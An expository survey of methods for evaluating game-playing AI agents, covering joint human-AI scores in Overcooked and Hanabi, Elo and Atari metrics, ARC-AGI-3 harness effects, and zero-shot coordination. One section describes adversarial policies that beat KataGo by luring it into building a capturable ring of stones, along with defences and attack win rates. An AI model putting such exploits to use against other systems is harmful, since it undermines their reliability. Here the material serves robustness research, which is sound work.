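# Evaluating the effects of AI agents on human collaborators and opponents

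## What can be measured when people play with or against an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Researchers have tested such programs on games since the early days of computing, because a game has fixed rules and ends in a score. They usually judge an agent by its score, its wins, or a rating calculated from them. But many agents play with people, as partners or opponents, and researchers can then also measure what the person and the agent achieve together, how much of it the person did, how far the person trusts the agent, and how well the person later plays without it. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

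### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it observes. It can be a lookup table, a list of hand-written rules or a neural network. A reward is a number that the game returns after an action, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole game. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The agent plays many games without being told which actions were right, and the training procedure makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Much of the difficulty is that reward often comes late. In a cooking game, for example, putting an onion in a pot brings no reward until somebody serves the soup. In self-play, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the agent's partners and opponents are copies of itself.

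Some policies are made without reinforcement learning. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had large language models write policies as program code and revise them after test games. These programs now have the best results for coordination between separately made agents in a newer version of the kitchen game described below. However a policy was made, measurement depends only on how it plays and with whom.

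### Partners, opponents and the space between

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the other's. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess or Go, one player's gain is always the other's loss; if the two payoffs add up to zero, the game is "zero-sum". Mixed-motive games cover the wide range between these. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team whose players also earn money for each goal they score themselves. Everyone still wants the team to win, but a player who passes to a better-placed teammate gives up a chance to earn that money.

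A human's mistake can raise an agent's score in a competitive game and lower it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the zero-sum tree, the agent plans for the worst case and takes a branch that guarantees it at least 3. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, the agent aims for a shared reward of 8, which depends on the person also making the best choice. The person makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst outcome available. An agent that has only encountered perfect play can therefore beat people easily and still be a poor partner for them. A long record of wins against humans is weak evidence about how well the same training method would work for cooperating with them.

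### The kitchen game and the card game

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, to study this problem. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. Each timestep, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. The standard test game lasts 400 timesteps, and a score of 200 means ten soups. The cooks can't stand on the same square, so much of the difficulty is in staying out of each other's way.

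Later experiments keep returning to the same five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is a single tight space where the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a job that is quicker from their side.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and trouble starts when one cook goes clockwise and the other doesn't.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a dish alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

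In the original Overcooked game, both players see the whole kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, restricted the view, hid the recipe and made it vary at random, so that partners have information to share. Other groups have changed the rules in other ways, so their scores aren't comparable. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used two recipes, order timers and bonuses for fast delivery, and one pairing of agents averaged over 800 points, which can't be compared with a score of 200 in the original game.

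Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. With two players, each holds five cards. On a turn a player does one of three things:

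- Give a hint, which means naming a colour or a number and pointing out every card of that kind in the partner's hand. This uses up one of eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of three lives.

In Hanabi, the team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25, but losing the third life reduces the whole score to 0. Bard and colleagues warn that much earlier research instead counted the cards played before the failure, so some older averages are higher than they would be under the published rule. Some shuffles also make 25 impossible. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released 1,858 two-player games between people, with an average score of 23.37. The lowest score was 13, so no team lost all three lives. These games came from an online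 community that shares written strategy, so the average should not be treated as what two ordinary people would score.

Hanabi is hard because hints are scarce. By Bard and colleagues' count, a team can give at most 29 in a game, while the 25 cards it wants to play each have both a colour and a number. Players make up the difference by inferring extra meaning from their partner's choice of hint. If a partner points out a single red card, for example, it is probably playable, since there would be little other reason to mention it. Such habits are called conventions, and they only work if both partners follow them. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned together to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, a convention that worked well for those agents but that no human partner would guess.

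### The agent, the pair and the person

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) uses V for the expected score of two policies that play as a team. In a shortened form of that notation, V(A, B) is the average score of A and B over many games.

Isolated performance is the agent's own skill, which can be measured without people. V(A, A) is the score of agent A with a copy of itself, and V(A, B) is its score with some other agent B. In competitive games, win rates and ratings measure this skill. People may be included as a benchmark or as opponents to beat, but the effects on them are not measured.

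When a person H takes one of the seats, the quantity measured is the joint score, V(H, A). Data for this score are harder to collect than for games between agents. Gessler and colleagues could average 500 games for every pairing of agents, while Siu and colleagues analysed three games per person with each agent. People also adapt to the agent as they play, which can raise the joint score. Carroll and colleagues noticed that some of their agents always took the same route to the serving counter, even with a person standing in it, and that scores rose as people learned to stand elsewhere.

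A joint score also doesn't show how much each partner contributed. Mixed teams of people and AI agents had done well in the video games *Dota* and *Capture the Flag*, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the advantage may have come from the AI system's individual ability rather than coordination. Reference scores help with this problem. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which studied 25 people in Coordination Ring, marked two on its chart of joint scores, one for a person playing alone and one for a person with an expert human partner.

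The change in the person is a difference between two situations. Let M be anything one can measure about the person: soups served, answers to a questionnaire, a score next week. Then the effect of agent A is

M(with A) − M(in the baseline condition),

where the baseline condition might be another agent, a human partner, or no partner. Without a named baseline the expression has no value, and "the agent helped" has no definite meaning. If M is how far people get towards their own goals, the difference is the human gain. If the researcher takes M after the agent has gone, it is a carry-over effect.

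A person's goal may differ from the one the reward measures. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes and a person who wants to make tomato soup. The agent, whose training partners all pursued the highest-reward soups, adds onions anyway. This makes a worthless mixed soup and hurts the joint score too. If the onions instead produced a valid order, the joint score would go up even though the person had failed to make tomato soup.

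When a person plays against an agent, their joint score is not a useful measure. In chess, for example, the two players' results always add up to one point. Evaluators can still measure the agent's skill and how the person changes, but a win rate measures only the agent's skill.

### Two invented agents

Suppose X and Y are two agents for Cramped Room. The numbers below are invented but realistic in size, and each is the average number of soups in a game of 400 timesteps. In Gessler and colleagues' tests, ordinary self-play agents scored 259 points in this kitchen, or about 13 soups. Carroll and colleagues put the score one person could earn there alone at about 220 points in roughly 1,200 timesteps, or a little under four soups per 400 timesteps.

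| Soups delivered | Notation | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agent and its own copy | V(A, A) | 13 | 11 |
| By the agent and a person together | V(H, A) | 10 | 8 |
| By the person's own hand, during those games | M during play | 2 | 5 |
| By the person later, without the agent | M afterwards | 3 | 5 |

For example, X might be fast and head for every finished soup, so the person would spend the game fetching onions and stepping aside, and would never have to think about when a pot is ready. Y might leave each soup to whoever is closer, so the team would deliver two fewer soups per game than with X, but the person would practice the whole job. With Y as the baseline, the effect of X on the person would be −3 soups during play and −2 afterwards.

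X is the better choice for someone who wants the most soup, and Y is the better choice for a teacher. Someone who wants to take part in the cooking would probably prefer Y too, but the table is weaker evidence for this because the number of soups a person delivers is a crude measure of their contribution. A person could fill every pot for X and still get credit for only two deliveries. Someone who only cares about the team's total has no reason to mind delivering few soups. The bottom row can only be measured in a kitchen where one cook can finish a soup alone, which rules out Forced Coordination.

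### Comparing conditions

Collecting numbers like these from real people requires a way to decide who plays with which agent. If participants choose, the keen gamers may all pick X, and the table will partly reflect differences between the players. With random assignment and enough people, the groups differ only by chance and by the agent.

In a between-person comparison, each participant experiences one condition. Carroll and colleagues had 60 people play all five kitchens, each with a single type of agent. In a within-person comparison, each participant experiences several conditions. Siu and colleagues had 241 people play four games with one Hanabi agent and four with another, and called the agents only the "first bot" and the "second bot". Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in a primer on experiments with people and robots, often prefer the within-person design where both are possible, because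 it needs fewer participants. Each person serves as their own control, so differences in skill or trust between people matter less. The 2025 study with order timers combined the two designs by having 119 people each play with three agents but in only one kitchen.

The weakness of within-person designs is order effects. People learn the game, get tired, or react to whatever is new, and these changes affect the results for agents they play later. Researchers usually randomize the order across participants, as Siu and colleagues did; they also dropped the first game with each agent from the analysis. A warm-up round helps too. Participants in *CooT* (2025) had one before playing seven agents in each of three kitchens, but beginners would still have gained a lot of experience over those 21 games.

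Varying the order in which people play with X and Y doesn't fix the solo scores in the bottom row of the table, because anyone who plays with both agents before playing alone may carry over effects from both. Measuring each agent's effect on solo play requires separate groups, preferably with a third that spends the same time practising alone. If that third group later delivers six soups, then people who played with Y, who deliver five, learned less than they would have by practising alone, and Y's only advantage over X is that it did less harm.

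Researchers measure trust and some other quantities mostly through questionnaires. The standard tool is the Likert scale, which *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) explains is a set of related statements, not a single question. Participants mark how much they agree with each statement, usually on five or seven options, and the researcher adds up the answers. A single statement gives a noisy reading and covers only one side of an attitude. Siu and colleagues, for instance, summed six seven-point items, including "I trust the bot to do the right thing", into a teamwork rating. Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers from a human-robot interaction conference and found only 3 that both designed their scales correctly and applied the right statistical tests.

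People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In one experiment that Schrum and colleagues cite, 60% of participants agreed with a statement, and 60% agreed when the researchers reversed its meaning. This habit may partly explain a high rating for a single agent. Comparing two agents on the same items is safer, because the habit shifts both ratings in the same direction.

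## Performance measured without human partners

Most published results for game-playing agents measure the agent's own skill, or isolated performance, which requires no questionnaires or control groups. These measures all compare the agent with something, and that choice affects the result more than readers can tell from the final number.

### Scores relative to a human player

Points in one video game mean nothing in another. A decent human player gets about 30 points in *Breakout* and several thousand in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed a common scale for DQN, an agent from the company DeepMind that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen image and the score. They used

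normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

where the random score is what a program gets by choosing its actions at random. Random play therefore comes out at 0% and the human reference player at 100%. In *Breakout*, random play averaged 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score was 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or about 1,327%. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves, DQN got no points and a normalised score of 0%.

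The human scores came from a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice at each game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed using human world records as the reference instead. *Breakout* has a maximum of 864 points, and replacing the tester's 31.8 with that maximum in the formula lowers DQN's score from 1,327% to about 46%. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the usual human reference scores in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Those reference scores had already been recorded, so the comparison didn't require anyone to play.

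### Elo ratings

In a two-player game the opponents supply the scale. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number R, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their result. If A plays B, then A's expected score is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)),

with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E(A)), where S is the actual result and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move.

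If A is rated 1600, B is rated 1400, and K is 20, the exponent is −0.5 and A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.316), or 0.76. If A wins, A gains 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points and B loses the same amount. If A loses, A loses 15.2 points, because an upset is stronger evidence that the ratings were wrong.

Only differences between Elo ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, so a rating of 2000 among language models isn't comparable with 2000 in a chess federation unless enough games connect the two groups. Elo also can't represent cycles. If one program always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, each beats one of the others and loses to one, so all three have the same rating, and Elo predicts an even contest in games whose results are certain. Adding a second copy of the scissors program moves the rock program to the top of the table.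 *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses cases like this and proposes a way of averaging results that redundant copies can't distort.

### Language models in Game Arena

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025, a public platform on which language models play strategic games against each other. The platform opened with a single-elimination chess exhibition between eight models, but its official ranking comes from an all-play-all system. Every pair of models plays over a hundred matches, which makes at least 2,800 matches for eight models. A knockout ranks players poorly because one unlucky match can remove a strong model and most pairs never meet.

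Google also published its harnesses, the software that connects a model to a game by presenting the position, passing on the model's move and enforcing the rules. Games are used as tests because winning is unambiguous and difficulty rises with the opponent's skill, so the test can stay hard as models improve. A high rank shows only how a model compares with the others in the table. At launch, Google expected specialised chess engines such as Stockfish to beat every leading language model.

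In February 2026 the platform added poker and Werewolf (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Werewolf is a team game that the models play entirely in conversation. The villagers try to work out which players are werewolves, while the werewolves try to deflect suspicion. Models have to play both sides, so they must be good at both lying and detecting lies to do well. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf and chess leaderboards.

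Kelly writes that Werewolf tests the abilities an agent needs for collaborating with people. It may, but all the players in this contest are models, so the ranking doesn't show whether those abilities carry over to people. An argument that persuades other language models might not persuade a person, and a model that detects inconsistencies in another model's votes might misread a person who votes on a hunch.

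### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly an agent works out a game it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation designed and runs the benchmark, which it released in March 2026, and explains the method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each environment is a small turn-based puzzle game with several levels, on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has some or all of five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers also left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. There are 25 public environments for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

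The human baseline came from 486 members of the public, who attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. The Foundation paid them at least $115 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. Ten people tried each environment, once each. For every level, the Foundation ranked those who completed it by the number of actions they used and took the upper median, which is the third-placed person when four or five finish.

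If that person needed h actions on a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. The Foundation squares the ratio because half marks for taking twice as many actions seemed too generous. Later levels have more weight because level 1 is practically a tutorial. In a game of five levels, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 5/15. If the baseline is 10 actions on every level, an agent that completes the first four in 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions but gets stuck on the fifth scores (1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0.25 + 4×0.25 + 0) / 15, or about 32%, for the game. An agent's total score is the average of its scores over all games.

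The *ARC-AGI-3* paper is slightly inconsistent about the bonus for beating the baseline. The text caps a level's score at 115%, while the formula would allow 1.15², or 132%. A separate cap limits each game's score to 100%, so the discrepancy affects that score only when a fast level makes up for a slow one.

The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the environments. It kept an environment if at least two of the ten testers finished every level, so the claim is true of people as a group, though many individuals failed. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. To score 100%, an agent has to do about as well as a middling finisher on every level of every game, which probably few of the 486 people could have done.

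When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The best of the four that the Foundation listed, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's own software. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page gives one figure per model and doesn't specify the harness. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) gives much lower standard-harness figures from the Foundation's results of 4 December.

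| Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory accounts for much of the difference between the columns. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

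The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. In ARC Prize's tests, the model scored 96.7% with the provider's harness and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. The harness can also reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 in the right-hand column but trails it by 11 points in the left.

This makes careless comparisons easy. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the widely repeated contrast between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to the use of two different harnesses. TNW had printed that contrast itself. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5, but OpenAI's figure came from the public games, which the Foundation considers easier and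 excludes from its official ranking.

According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Foundation objects to software written specifically for this benchmark. Its *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, a result that gives no information about the agent.

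Frieder's (2026) competition entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open-source model on limited hardware without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, and saves confirmed rules and discarded guesses in files. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices, so the score measures the performance of the whole system rather than the skill of the language model alone.

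The formula represents people as a constant, h. The human testers played alone and never interacted with an agent. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the provider's harness, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence about how quickly Astra learns a puzzle game. The experiment could not show whether people solving the puzzles with Astra's help would enjoy them more or learn anything.

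### Professionals as opponents

People took part as opponents in the best-known tests of game-playing agents. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the era, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 at the strategy game *StarCraft II* in December 2018, and a later version was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the world champions at *Dota 2* in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

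Like any win rate, these results measured only the agents. An effect on Lee would be a difference between how Lee played after the match and how he would have played without it, and a score of 4–1 contains neither quantity. (What people have learned from Go and chess programs is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

A test that measures an agent's performance well can be a poor way to study its effects on people. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019), AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server so that knowing they faced a machine wouldn't change how opponents played. This was sensible for estimating a rating, but it was meant to remove the reactions to an AI opponent that researchers studying human effects would want to record.

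### From a higher score to a benefit for people

These tests have advantages over experiments with human partners. A person can learn a game for the first time only once, so a study of people learning a game alongside an agent would need new participants for every new model. The Foundation collected its baseline before release and can compare any later model with it. Another laboratory can check the result by running the same games with the same harness. Isolated tests are usually cheap too, although ARC-AGI-3 is an exception. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at about $13 before bonuses. Even in this case, testing without human partners saves a lot of recruitment and time.

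They also track skill. Between March and November, the best standard-harness score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, which is hard to explain unless the models got much better at working out unfamiliar games. But the leading models all score between 97% and 100% with their preferred harnesses, so the remaining differences are weak evidence of which is more capable.

People who read these results often want to know more than which agent is most skilled. A company choosing an assistant, or a player looking for a teammate, may go from the leaderboard to a decision by an argument like this:

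1. A higher score means more skill.
2. More skill means a better result once a person takes part.
3. A better result is better for the person.

Kelly's remark about Werewolf and collaboration depends on the second step. The second and third steps can be checked only with people in the experiment. The first can be checked without them, but harnesses are one reason to interpret the scores carefully, since a higher score may come from better memory settings around the same model. Go provides a harder test.

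KataGo is an open-source Go program with a rating far above that of any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept KataGo fixed and trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs can beat it. If the adversary's Elo rating were 2,000 points below KataGo's (an invented but not absurd gap), the Elo formula would give it an expected score of about 1 in 100,000 against KataGo.

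The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high until the stones can no longer escape. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo program, with no computer help during play.

KataGo's rating accurately summarized its results against the opponents it had met. Those were mostly other strong programs and copies of itself, and none of them tried to form a ring of stones. It is a mistake to treat the rating as a property of KataGo alone, because it also depends on that pool of opponents. On average KataGo is much better at Go than Pelrine, and a player who wants a strong opponent for ordinary games can rely on its rating. The rating is not enough for someone who needs KataGo never to fail badly.

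*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences against adversarial attacks on Go programs. In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from a known attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the usual one. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

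Even a program that has been trained against its known weaknesses can have others that are not reflected in its rating. A higher rating is good evidence of more skill against similar opponents under the same conditions, which is enough for many purposes. To support a stronger claim, an evaluator has to let someone try to make the agent lose, and publish the worst result alongside the average.

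## Playing with unfamiliar partners

KataGo's rating depended on its opponents, and an agent's dependence on its partners is much easier to see in cooperative games. An agent can score almost perfectly with a copy of itself but fail with an unfamiliar partner, even if that partner is just as skilled and both earn the same reward.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the failure with a small game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

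Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers. Both players are copies of one policy, so if the policy happens to choose lever 4 more often than the others, lever 4 pays off more often, and training reinforces that choice until both copies pull it every time. They then score 1.0, the maximum. But the nine levers are equivalent, so another training run with a different random seed could end on any of them. Two agents from separate runs pull the same lever with probability 1/9, so their expected score is about 0.11.

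The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can identify from the rules alone. If both choose it for that reason, they score 0.9. Self-play never settles on this lever, because 0.9 is less than 1.0.

The 0.9 lever can be the better choice even if the stranger probably won't pull it. Suppose the stranger pulls it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, with equal probability. Pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9q on average, and pulling any one of the others earns (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is better whenever q is above 1/9.1, or about 11%.

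The choice of lever 4 is a convention, like the hint habits in Hanabi. The direction in which cooks circulate in the Coordination Ring kitchen is another. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked at how separately trained agents move from the bottom left corner of that kitchen when holding an onion. Some tend to move up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others tend to move right.

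### Self-play and cross-play scores

Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practice or prior agreement. In the strict version that Hu and colleagues had in mind, several designers build agents separately, and the agents must play well together at the first attempt. The designers may agree beforehand on a learning method, but not on the strategies it produces. Later papers often use the term for coordination with any unfamiliar partner, including a person who has never heard of the learning method.

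To measure this, researchers train the same method several times with different seeds, the random numbers that start each run. Call the resulting agents A₁ to A_S, and let V(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) be the average score with Aᵢ in the first seat and Aⱼ in the second. Then

self-play score = (1/S) × the sum of V(Aᵢ, Aᵢ) over all i,

intra-algorithm cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) × the sum of V(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) over all i ≠ j.

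If another method produces agents B₁ to B_T, then

inter-algorithm cross-play score = 1/(2ST) × the sum of V(Aᵢ, Bⱼ) + V(Bⱼ, Aᵢ) over all i and j.

For example, suppose three self-play agents in the lever game have settled on levers 2, 5 and 5. Each scores 1.0 with a copy of itself, so the self-play score is 1.0. Of the six ordered pairings of different agents, only the two between the lever-5 agents succeed, so the cross-play score is 2/6, or 0.33. With more training runs, the average cross-play score would approach 0.11.

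Papers often report the gap between the two scores as a sign of how far agents rely on private conventions. A small gap can be misleading, though, because agents that play badly with everyone have one too. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, compared seven training methods in Overcooked, with ten seeds each. These are four of their results in Counter Circuit:

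| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 158 | 32 | 126 |
| Maximum entropy population | 87 | 83 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 | 107 | 4 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 78 |

The maximum entropy method, which rewards variety among an agent's training partners, has a gap of only 4. State blocking, Kang and colleagues' own method, has a gap of 78, but its cross-play score is twice as high. The cross-play score is the more important measure when choosing an agent to play with unfamiliar partners.

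### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, changes self-play so that arbitrary conventions no longer help. In each training game, the two copies of the agent see the same game under different labels, so one copy's lever 4 might be the other's lever 7. Preferring lever 4 is therefore useless, but the copies can still coordinate on the 0.9 lever, which never swaps labels because no other lever has the same reward. Over 30 training runs, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs. Self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed when paired with agents from other runs.

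In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colours between two copies of an agent during training. One copy's red hint may reach the other as a blue hint, so they can't rely on a convention like "red means play your newest card". Hu and colleagues tested this with 12 agents per method, varying the seed or network design between agents, and ran 10,000 games for each pairing. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether their own hidden cards were playable.

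| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods' cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07, but their self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so self-play alone doesn't show which methods work well with unfamiliar partners. One self-play agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

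Other-Play doesn't remove every convention. Shuffling the colours doesn't affect a rule that treats all colours alike. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Designers must also know in advance which parts of a game are interchangeable. Gessler and colleagues point out that in Overcooked this depends on the kitchen, because swapping "up" and "down" leaves the game unchanged only if the kitchen is symmetrical.

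Relabelling also leaves some ties unbroken. Suppose two players choose between two equal levers, play two rounds, and happen to match in the first. They will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Renaming the levers doesn't turn one rule into the other, so separate training runs may adopt different rules. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a two-stage lever game and adds a tie-breaking step to Other-Play.

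### Seeds and independent implementations

Zero-shot coordination is supposed to work between agents from separate designers, but researchers nearly always test it on agents trained with one team's code and different random seeds. Two laboratories that implemented Other-Play from its published description would make many small programming choices differently, so their agents might fail to coordinate with each other even if agents from the same laboratory coordinated well.

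In August 2026, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether this happens (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*). They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The versions differed in details such as network type, starting weights and learning-rate schedule, and each produced eight agents. Wolski and colleagues discarded the 11 versions with self-play scores below 5 and paired the agents from the rest.

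Agents from the same version scored 4.89 together on average (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions scored 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). So in this case different seeds were a good substitute for different implementations, as many papers had assumed. But one team wrote all the versions, so they all reflect that team's understanding of the algorithm. Two laboratories might disagree about something more basic, such as which parts of the game are interchangeable. Wolski and colleagues also tested only one game and one coordination method.

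Their paper includes a warning that a few weak agents can distort an average, because they affect a large share of the pairings when every agent plays every other. In one version, three of the eight agents were much weaker than the others. Similarly, in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi tests, removing the worst of the 12 Other-Play agents raised the cross-play score from 15.32 to 18.28.

### Agreement among agents and agreement with people

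Hu and colleagues also tested two agents with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent, without being told anything about either. The researchers used every deck once with each agent, with different people each time, so that neither agent got easier cards.

The self-play agent scored much lower with people than with agents like itself. It scored 23.99 with its copy and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed, but 9.15 with people, and 85% of its games with people ended with the loss of all three lives. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and 45% of its games ended that way. It did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

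Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing the third life, which raises both human averages. Under the published rule, those games would score zero. Only three of the 20 games with the self-play agent would then earn points, so its average could be at most 3.75.

A cross-play score of 20.99 therefore didn't mean that people could play with the agent. One reason is that agents from the same method have the same training procedure and usually similar networks, so they can arrive at the same odd habit independently. Testing with agents from other methods helps, but those agents have usually learned from simulated games too and may never have encountered a person's mistakes.

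People also bring knowledge that the formal problem leaves out. Two people faced with ten real levers might both pull the one on the far left. Economists call such a choice a focal point, meaning one that people converge on because of shared experience, even though the payoffs don't single it out. Other-Play is designed to ignore labels and positions, so it can't use this knowledge. The strict version of zero-shot coordination also assumes that everyone has agreed on the learning method, which no human partner has done.

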